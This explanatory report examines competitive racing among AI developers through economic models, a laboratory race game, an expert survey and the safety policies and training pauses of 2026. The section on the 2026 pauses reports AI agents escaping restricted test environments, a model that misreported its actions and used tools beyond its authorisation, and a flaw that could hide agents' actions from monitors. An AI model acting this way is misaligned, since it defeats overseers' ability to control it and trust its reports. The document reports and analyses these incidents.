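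| | 5% on safety research | 25% on safety research |
|---|---|---|
| **50% on capability research** | 75% | 46% |
| **5% on capability research** | 40% | 12% |

Each measure alone leaves a risk of at least 40 per cent. Together they leave 12 per cent, with a takeoff of about 33 months. The combination works better because the larger safety effort has almost twice as long to build up knowledge. It would work less well in practice if safety research also made AI more capable, which the AI Futures Project assumes would have the same effect as giving capability research another 5 per cent of compute.

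### Risk compensation

The labs that speed up after a safety improvement are an example of risk compensation. Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that uses AI as its running example, the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR stock-car racing, where going a little faster can greatly improve a driver's chance of winning. Airlines have much less to gain from recklessness, since it would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money.

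The essay shows that the effect can be large even without a rival. In its model, a single lab chooses the capability *C* of the system it deploys, after others have done an amount *S* of safety work. The probability that the system causes no catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*). The lab values a catastrophe at 0 and a good outcome at *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. Its expected value, e^(−*C*/*S*)(*C* + *k*), is highest at *C* = *S* − *k*, or at *C* = 0 if *S* is smaller than *k*.

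When *k* = 1, a lab with *S* = 1 deploys nothing, and survival is certain. If *S* is 2, the lab deploys a system with *C* = 1, and the chance of survival is 61 per cent. If *S* is 4, it chooses *C* = 3, and the chance falls to 47 per cent. In this example, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely because it makes a dangerous system worth deploying. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

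The effect reverses once users have little left to gain from taking more risk. If the lab gains nothing from raising *C* above 3, increasing *S* from 4 to 12 raises the chance of survival from 47 to 78 per cent. So risk compensation is likely to cancel or outweigh a safety gain when a catastrophe is worse than doing without the technology and safety concerns are making users hold back a lot. Even then, safety improves for a while because users take time to respond.

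*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft on races between states, reaches a similar condition for rivals. In each period of the race, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by between 0 and 1, depending on the enmity between them.

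In one example, the penalty for losing is only 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If each use of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster, both states can hold back at first, and they deploy only the weaker version if they draw level. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version. Under the draft's rules, safety research that lowers the risk per use from 22 to 16 per cent raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4 to about 17 per cent. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available.

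Once both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage, they cannot become any less cautious, so any further safety improvement reduces the overall risk. Bitter rivals reach this point sooner, because they will deploy even a very dangerous version. Safety research therefore reduces risk most reliably when the competitors are most reckless. Where rivals are still cautious, the draft suggests that researchers might make the weaker version safer, or wait to share their results until they can substantially reduce the risk of the powerful version.

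Some of the same researchers developed a related model in which companies trade safety against performance. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a complete offset of safety gains in that model as an edge case, highly unlikely in practice. A complete offset requires both a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for determining who wins. Companies already close to the limit of what they can build also compensate less.

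Whether AI developers are close to that limit is disputed. A reader of *Notes on risk compensation* argued that the world was going at nearly full speed, in which case safety work is simply good. The author agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but expected developers to hold back more once they could build systems that promised enormous benefits and carried large risks. Gan's labs have some room to speed up, since they start with half their compute on capability research and can raise that to 95 per cent. This helps explain why they give back part, but not all, of a safety gain.

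### Restraint by one lab, publication and audits

A single lab can slow down without waiting for a rule. If one of Gan's three labs cuts its capability research to the 0.06 per cent that a common rule would set, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve. Most of this reduction comes from the first lab's own cut, since by Gan's formulas the risk would still fall to about 61 per cent if its rivals did not slow down.

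Milder restraint also achieves less than a third of what the same limit would achieve if every lab kept it:

| Restrained lab's capability share | Rivals' share | Risk if only one lab slows down | Risk if all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals do not always do the same. They would speed up if the prize were somewhat smaller compared with the labs' other value. A joint but voluntary pledge would not last, because each lab would gain by breaking it. At the speed the rule would set, another month of delay is worth 0.25 per cent, far below the 8.25 per cent that makes a lab willing to wait.

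Having fewer labs lowers the risk about as much as a large increase in safety research. Two racing labs face a 53 per cent risk, almost the same as three labs that each devote 25 per cent of their compute to safety. Four or five labs put everything except the fixed safety share into capability research, and the risk rises to 81 per cent. These figures assume that the total hazard at any given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab adds its own hazard, the labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

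Gan also finds that complete openness could replace a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all three would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, which would end the contest. Each lab's research would also advance the others and add to a danger they all share, so each lab would take account of the full effect of its own speed. All three would then slow to the pace that a common rule would set.

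Real releases fall short of this. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until then, and any research it keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals can read the findings too. Gan counts only the danger from AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, so the model also leaves out people who would use published findings to do harm. The result is best read as an explanation of why secrecy encourages racing, because it leaves out too much to serve as advice to publish everything.

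The AI Futures Project wants openness for a narrower purpose, to discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety research. It would require them to use a share of their compute for safety research and to publish the results and, with a few exceptions, the code. It doubts that a regulator could tell the two kinds of research apart, but a company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay for the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors. The requirement would start at about 5 per cent of compute, low enough to do little harm even if companies used that whole share for capabilities.

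Gan predicts that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but lets each lab choose its own speed. The hurdle stays at 8.25 per cent. If auditors got the labs to do more safety research, the risk would fall, but the labs would offset part of that reduction by racing harder. Turning the Accord's controls into law would make them binding but would still not limit speed. Gan does not model how well auditors do their work.

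Audits can slow a race if they come with a limit on risk. In the AI Futures Project's preferred long-term scheme, independent assessors estimate how dangerous each company's work will be over a coming period, and the government caps that risk. A company near the cap has to slow down or become safer, and can speed up if it shows that doing so is safe.

### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions in Gan's model, and so is the number of labs. The AI Futures Project gives them "for the sake of example", right after its writers say they are highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is. The same example supposes that capping companies' risk would lower the danger to about 40 per cent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how much researchers must learn from a month of safety research,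 so the value of delay in the model depends on one illustrative guess.

Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so. At that speed, a month of delay is worth 8.25 per cent. The other two parts of the hurdle account for only 0.75 percentage points, so the contest must supply the remaining 7.5. Because this figure is derived from the assumed race, it isn't evidence that a head start is actually worth that much.

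The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap to the common rule's 6 per cent. If each lab first takes full account of the hazard from its own research, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 per cent. The two causes multiply each other, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger needs three times as much benefit before it will accept a disadvantage, including falling behind.

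The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous to begin with. Gan repeats the calculation for a race that carries a 25 per cent risk:

| | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Value of a month at racing speed | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Contest's share of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
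| Average | 65% | 44% |

If the risk is 10 per cent, a month of delay is worth only 0.63 per cent. Labs would then race past the assumed speed even without a prize, because they want their rewards early and ignore most of the hazard. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 per cent, though the researchers were not asked about a race at full speed. A common rule would still slow the labs at a 10 per cent risk, since 0.63 is more than 0.25, but there would be much less danger to remove.

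The results also change with the length of takeoff. A takeoff that would last 36 months at full speed takes 84 months under a common rule, with a 4 per cent risk remaining. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, labs do not settle on a 50 per cent share, however strong or weak the contest. At the baseline strength of contest, they put as much compute as they can into capability research.

Because the labs in Gan's model earn nothing from customers during the race, they are willing to stop serving customers altogether when safety research improves or more rivals appear. Real companies need the revenue, so they would probably offset less of a safety gain than the labs in the model do.

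The model may also overstate the benefit of the common rule. A lab under the rule spends about 64 of the 69 months in the first half of the climb in capability, by Gan's formulas. In the model, researchers learn as much about the final, most dangerous systems in each of those months as in a month spent working with systems close to them. The AI Futures Project thinks the most useful time comes late, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with the research. It therefore criticises any rule that holds research compute to a constant share. A rule that put most of the delay near the end might do better.

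### What could make research matter more

Gan treats safety research and capability research as separate activities, but the AI Futures Project expects most real research to be a mixture of the two. Developers would adopt a method that made AI both safer and more useful even if no rule required it. *Notes on risk compensation* mentions training models on people's ratings of their answers. This made models more reliable, and may also have made companies comfortable with releasing more capable ones.

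Such a method speeds up progress, which leaves less time for other safety research. If it shortened Gan's takeoff from 18 months to 14.6 and had no other effect, the risk would rise from 75 to 81 per cent. It would reduce the risk overall if it also removed more than about 18 per cent of the cumulative hazard, provided the labs did not respond by racing even harder.

The model probably underestimates safety research in another way. Each lab's compute grows eightfold over the 18 months, as does the amount it uses for safety. Yet Gan assumes that a month of safety research produces no more knowledge at the end than at the beginning, but that capability research speeds up as AI takes over the work. If AI can also speed up safety research, knowledge will grow faster than Gan assumes, most of all in the last few months. Slowing down at that stage would then also be more valuable.

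Research may also change what developers believe. The labs Gan describes all agree on how dangerous AI is, but real developers do not. The commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* thought much technical safety work is valuable because it helps people agree on how large the risks are and how much each precaution reduces them. Where most developers are already holding back, such research could restrain one that sees less danger and would otherwise go ahead.

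## Evidence that competition makes developers take more risk

Models of races predict that developers will take more risk when a rival is close, but they can't show whether anyone behaves that way. Nobody can test this directly by comparing how the same real company behaves with and without pressure from rivals, so the evidence consists of a laboratory game, expert opinions, and what companies have done and the reasons they gave.

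### A race for two pounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reported on a game in which people recruited online played companies in a technology race, in anonymous pairs. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which took them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which took them one and a half. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

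In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

Only the winner, or both players if they tied, risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent risk of losing everything.

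These rules make a little risk very attractive. The table gives a player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, calculated from the rules:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once and the rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

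A single Unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who never takes a risk. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, one Unsafe round in nine brings a risk of only 10 per cent. At the two higher risk levels, both players do badly if both always choose Unsafe, much as the scooter firms do if both are reckless. But at the lowest level, two players who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe.

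Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before they collected data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected Unsafe choices to be related to a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict what they did in the race.

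The group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after they had seen how the first players behaved, and about 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the group at 60 per cent risk. The difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and risk preference.

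### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. They had not registered these analyses in advance, so the results are better treated as hypotheses to test in the next experiment.

The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. If a player has just chosen Safe in a level race and has a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe next, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round raises that chance to about 65 per cent in the main regression. In the preregistered model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the chance rises only to about 57 per cent, and the effect just misses the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057). Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs that had settled into Unsafe play, where each player's last move predicts the other's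 next move without causing it.

The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risk is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players have just chosen Safe, being one step behind raises a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 per cent. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048) in a regression that includes each player's first choice, and not significant when the first choice is left out or in the registered model. If both have just chosen Unsafe, the same regression implies that being one step behind *lowers* a 50 per cent chance to about 45 per cent.

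Fernández Domingos and Han simulated the same game on a computer, letting strategies spread when they earned more than others. Always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, the best strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. At 90 per cent, it was to open with Safe and then copy. So copying can be profitable as well as habitual. But the researchers chose these strategies after seeing how people had played, and in the version of the simulation that best fits the players, earnings only weakly influence which strategy people adopt.

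Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone more reckless. That would have required a comparison group who played alone for similar rewards. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they varied only the private risk and kept the competition constant. They cite older experiments on contests that come closer to testing this, in which people often took more risk when only the winner was paid or when they had little chance of winning. Those results varied with the rules and the players' standing, and few of the contests were repeated races in which risk builds up.

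Companies also differ from the players in some ways that encourage more risk and others that encourage less. An unsafe AI system can harm people outside the company, so a company bears less of the harm from its own risks than a player did, and the prize is far larger than £2. But the players had no customers or reputation to lose, and no regulators. They also saw every choice their rival made, whereas a developer can see a rival launch a product but usually can't see how carefully the rival tested it. The developer may therefore cut corners because it wrongly believes its rival did.

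Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation, and not only address individual risk. The copying gives some support to that conclusion. The finding that a higher maximum risk deterred no one is weaker support, because even at the highest level, one Unsafe round against a rival who always chose Safe added about 40 points to a player's expected total. A large penalty for the first Unsafe round might have worked better than one that grew with the number of Unsafe rounds.

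### What experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Experts rated the severity of only the risks on which they claimed expertise, and 68 claimed expertise on "competitive dynamics".

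These experts gave competition a severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with the two other highest-rated risks, dangerous AI capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition within five years at 16.6 per cent on average. Catastrophes included events causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts estimated that practical, cost-effective precautions would lower the chance to 7 per cent, one of the largest reductions across the 24 risks.

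The ratings do not test whether competition makes developers less careful, because the definition given to the experts already included this effect. It described developers or states racing for advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". An expert who doubted the connection could only give a low score, which would look the same as a low score from someone who accepted the connection but expected little harm.

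The written comments help explain why people believe this. One expert expected companies to release models even when their own staff thought serious harm was probable, and compared them with car and chemical manufacturers. Another thought the industry could easily cool the race, since no developer wants an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the public backlash that would follow. This expert suggested that developers police each other through an insurance company owned by its policyholders. A third changed their ratings after reading the other comments, reasoning that corner-cutting and pressure to deploy could cause quite severe harm. Experts in a Delphi study are supposed to persuade each other in this way, so their agreement does not amount to dozens of independent confirmations.

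Saeri and colleagues give several reasons to treat the percentages with caution. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than other experts, and may be most worried about the risks they specialize in. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy did. Only nine panel members said they worked for a leading AI company, so few could have seen a release decision from inside. When all panel members chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competition was not among the five most common choices.

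### Shorter safety tests

The most direct report of a company taking less care under pressure came from the Financial Times in April 2025. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous abilities, compared with months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in March 2023, had been given six months. People familiar with the testing told the newspaper that it had become less thorough and that OpenAI was rushing because of competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it was confident in its methods.

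OpenAI did not dispute that the tests had become shorter, but it disputed what this meant. Tests can get shorter without getting worse, as with the scooter firms' faster test rig. But automation helps only with dangers that people already know how to test for. Someone probing a model by hand may need weeks to discover a capability nobody had thought to check for.

The insiders' account of the motive is better evidence than an outsider's guess, because they knew the schedule and heard the discussions. However, it does not separate the effect of competition from other causes. Between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI gained several strong rivals, but it also acquired automated tests, learned from earlier models what to look for, and began to release models more often. Any of these changes could have shortened testing. The effect of competition would be clearer if OpenAI had cut testing most for models it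 launched shortly before or after a rival's. Checking this would require the testing dates for every model, including those that attracted no news coverage.

### Safety policies that mention rivals

A few days after that report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards it requires before it deploys models with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI could now lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It first had to confirm that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It also had to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

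There is a reasonable argument for this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards turn away 1,000 people a year who want help with an attack and can't get it elsewhere. If a rival then releases an equally capable model that helps anyone, and 900 of those people use it, OpenAI's safeguards stop only 100 people a year but cost as much as before.

If several developers applied the same reasoning, though, standards could fall across the industry. If safeguards could be scored out of 10 and one careless company released a system at 3, each of the others might drop from 8 to 4 and still be stricter than that company. The second to drop could truthfully say that its change made little difference, because attackers already had two weaker systems to choose from. OpenAI's requirement to announce any change would at least let outsiders see this happening.

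In this case the policy itself is tied to competition, because a rival's conduct triggers the clause. But the clause sets out only what OpenAI would permit itself to do, so it is not evidence that OpenAI has reduced a safeguard. It shows that OpenAI expected it might one day want to respond to a less careful rival and preferred to set conditions beforehand.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. The policy ties the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

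Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is the clearest statement by a leading company that rivals were a reason to weaken a promise. Anthropic also cited other difficulties, including the uncertain science of judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and the lack of government action. A company that only wanted the revenue from its next model would have reason to give the same explanation, and the published policy doesn't show how much each motive counted.

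Anthropic's argument also depends on what its rivals would do. In Gan's model, where all developers are equally careful, a developer that slows down alone still reduces the danger considerably. For a lone pause to increase the danger, the other developers would have to be much less careful than the one that paused, or the one that paused would have to lose influence it would otherwise have used well. Every developer has some reason to believe that both conditions hold in its own case.

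Like OpenAI's clause, the new policy changed a promise and did not by itself remove a safeguard from any model. Anthropic's actions later in the year show that a company can drop its obligation to pause and still choose to pause.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI agents that companies were training or testing repeatedly escaped their restricted environments and reached outside computer systems. On 18 August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it stopped part of the training that prepares models for release, for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

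OpenAI stopped again in September, this time halting training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company cut off the models' internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. It fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. The Press Trust of India dated the incident behind the pause to 20 September, so the halt lasted at most eleven days.

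OpenAI also confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in internal tests. It did not always describe accurately what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond the task a user had authorised and tried to use outside tools without clear permission.

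A replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that this was days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and that OpenAI claimed the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful one on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The timing is consistent with a company in a close race, but also with repairs that simply took until November.

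Anthropic's delay was longer, and the company gave a different reason for it. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next flagship model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident caused the delay. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards and closer alignment with human values than it could have achieved in November.

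According to UA.News, dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to safety, monitoring and related teams, and more than a hundred other employees were following. Anthropic had also dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun to train sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. The delay was still in force in early December.

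### How much the pauses count against the race

In these decisions, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some time for safety, even though they were each other's main competitors. Competition could still have made them take less care than they otherwise would have. A company might pause for two weeks in a race and for six months if it had no rivals, and an observer would see only the two weeks.

OpenAI's pauses are also weaker evidence than they look, because it had little choice but to pause some of the work. A company whose agents escape from their test environments has to find out how they did it, and further training of the same agents might produce more escapes. The timing of the restart is more informative. The Straits Times reports that by the time OpenAI announced it had resumed, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several new weaknesses in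 its internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge whether OpenAI waited until it was safe to restart or restarted sooner because of competitive pressure.

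Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary care, since no incident forced it. It came after Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and less than two weeks after OpenAI had claimed the better model, so Anthropic does not appear to have waited until it was safely ahead to slow down. But Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would continue and would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, so it could afford to wait more easily than a company short of money. Amodei still wanted the government to bind every developer, because he thought only a law could ensure wide compliance.

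Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a summary by Inc. Russia. Some people inside the companies doubted that restraint would last. They feared that commercial interests and competition could influence release decisions, since a company that delays a release can lose customers and its technical lead. Anthropic told Axios that it was prepared to slow down or postpone releases even if it lost money. It added that keeping a model from the public does not make it safe, because the model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it.

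This last point affects how to weigh the shelved release as evidence. By not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI protected its customers from a model that exceeded its instructions. If a company keeps using such a model internally, above all to help build the next one, it loses sales but little speed. Pausing training sets a company back more in the race, and OpenAI's pauses were the shorter ones.

### What rivals did meanwhile

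Other developers kept launching products. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a Nikkei count of 16 models launched by ten leading Chinese companies in September 2026. It puts the American total that month at at least 10 to 12, including variants and updates. On the day OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it said was more than 30 per cent faster than the previous version at the same price.

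OpenAI launched a product within a week of resuming training. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that in the first days of October, Anthropic released the cheap model Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI began to introduce a new version of ChatGPT, and Google announced an agent for office work. The three companies did this within a month of their chief executives publicly agreeing that the race should slow down.

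Launches are a poor measure of whether anyone took advantage of the pauses. A model released in September was largely trained before then, and a cheap version of an existing model adds little to the danger at the frontier. Without figures for earlier months, NDTV's numbers can't show whether rivals sped up, slowed down or kept the same pace. The numbers do show that one company's pause did not stop the others from releasing models, and that OpenAI had to expect to fall somewhat behind by waiting.

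Anthropic also added safeguards to Sonnet 5.5 while competing on speed and price. The model's hacking abilities had come close to those of more advanced models, so Anthropic gave it protections previously reserved for them, 吕 reports. It refuses some dangerous requests and passes others to a different model. Because the model was released with safeguards, it gave OpenAI no grounds under its 2025 policy to lower its own requirements, and the policy's clause on rivals that release without safeguards remains a prediction.

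### Commercial reasons to be careful

A company may be cautious because caution is profitable. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to complete complicated tasks with less supervision. A customer who gives such a model access to a computer account needs it to stay within its instructions and report truthfully what it did. A model that fails at this is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI might have shelved Astra even if it had cared only about sales. 吕 makes the related point that the fault undermined the basic purpose of an agent.

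Developers also have to consider the courts, regulators and their reputation. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues generally rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable to the risks of AI for these reasons. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. With that many possible complainants, OpenAI had a self-interested reason to tighten its controls.

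These incentives are strongest for harms that are frequent, visible and easy to trace to one company, and weakest for the most severe harms. One of the experts pointed out that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI able to automate the whole economy, but nobody would be left to hold them liable if the same AI caused human extinction. Because customers can't observe this risk and no lawsuit could follow extinction, neither customer demand nor legal liability gives a company much guidance on how long to test for it.

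Competition can strengthen or weaken the commercial case for care, depending on what buyers notice. If buyers can tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one, competition pushes developers to make agents reliable, because a company that rushes out a bad one loses customers to its rivals. If buyers can see only speed, price and benchmark scores, competition rewards the developers who spend least on everything else. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra concerned a fault that users would soon have noticed. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining is harder to explain commercially, since customers had not yet seen the model, although some of the work, such as protecting the model from theft, also protected the company's most valuable property.

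## Why agreements on safety are hard to reach and keep

Amodei wanted a law because he doubted that every developer would slow down voluntarily. Companies can also set a common rule by contract, and states can set one by treaty. Any such rule has to specify whom it binds, what it limits, how others will discover a breach, and what happens to a party that breaks it. Most of the attempts of 2026 leave at least two of these unspecified.

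### What an agreement has to settle

A limit on release is the easiest kind to check, because anyone can see a product go on sale. Musk leaned towards such a limit when he responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown. He thought research was unlikely to slow but said companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But a limit on release alone would do little to slow the race, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

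A rule can also require developers to test their models and stop if the results are bad. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause some of its work. The other developers, once notified, would pause related work too, and all would resume only when they had adequate precautions in place. A developer that stopped after finding a danger would then not fall behind the others, provided everyone accepts the tests.

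A limit on computing power is easier to define, since developers can calculate in advance how many operations a training run needs. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. A limit on the speed of progress comes closest to the purpose of a slowdown, but the parties must first agree on how to measure capability.

Whatever the limit, a party may gain by secretly exceeding it. Let *G* be its expected gain from cheating, *q* the chance that others detect it, and *F* the penalty if they do. A party that considers only its own payoff complies when

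*qF* > *G*.

Suppose a company expects to make an extra $300 million by secretly training a model beyond the limit. If inspectors catch one in five such breaches and the penalty is $1 billion, the expected penalty is $200 million, so cheating is profitable. Doubling either the inspectors' success rate or the penalty raises the expected penalty to $400 million, and the company complies.

Penalties don't deter cheating when the prize is very large. If a company could make $100 billion by cheating, only a penalty above $100 billion would deter it, even if it were certain to be caught, and few companies could pay that much. With a prize that large, the agreement needs a way to detect and stop cheating before it pays off.

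Without a court or regulator to enforce a safety agreement, the usual penalty for breaking it is that the other parties abandon it too. Askell and colleagues point out that rivals who deal with each other repeatedly have reason to cooperate early, to build trust and avoid retaliation. But if AI advances so fast that one company could soon leave the rest far behind, its rivals may have no later chance to retaliate. Retaliation also restarts the race for everyone, so a company may doubt that its rivals would go through with it.

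### Trust and payoffs

A company may be willing to keep an agreement but fear that its rival will not. Askell and colleagues express its choice with five quantities. Let *p* be the chance it gives to its rival cooperating. Its payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it alone defects and *d* if both defect. It does better to cooperate when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

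Five factors therefore favour cooperation: high trust that the other side will cooperate (high *p*), a large shared benefit from cooperating (high *a*), little to lose by cooperating alone (*b* not too low), little to gain by cheating a cooperative rival (low *c*), and a bad outcome for both if both defect (low *d*).

Trust is useless on its own in the scooter race, where *a* is 8, *b* is 3, *c* is 11 and *d* is 6. The short test pays more whatever *p* is. The payoffs have to change before trust can matter. In this table each row keeps the changes in the rows above it:

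| Change, in millions of dollars | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Trust needed to choose the long test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 3, 11, 6 | No amount is enough |
| A firm that cuts its test while its rival does not pays a fine of 4 | 8, 3, 7, 6 | More than 75% |
| A firm left testing alone receives 2 in compensation | 8, 5, 7, 6 | More than 50% |
| Each firm loses 2 more if both cut their tests | 8, 5, 7, 4 | None |

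AI companies do well on some of these factors and badly on others. Askell and colleagues expect close rivals to find cooperation hardest, because each has more to gain by cheating and so more reason to suspect the other. OpenAI and Anthropic were close rivals in 2026. But an accident at one company could cause a public backlash against all of them, which lowers *d*. The companies could also agree on safety and still compete on price, speed and everything else.

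In its 2018 charter, OpenAI tried to give a leading rival less reason to hurry. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with suitable values that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a project qualified, so a rival could hardly rely on the promise.

Other industries have regulated themselves with mixed success. Askell and colleagues compare the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, which they suggest may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions. The comparison covers only two industries, but it fits the condition for compliance, since a public regulator can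 increase both *q* and *F*.

### Outsiders and hidden work

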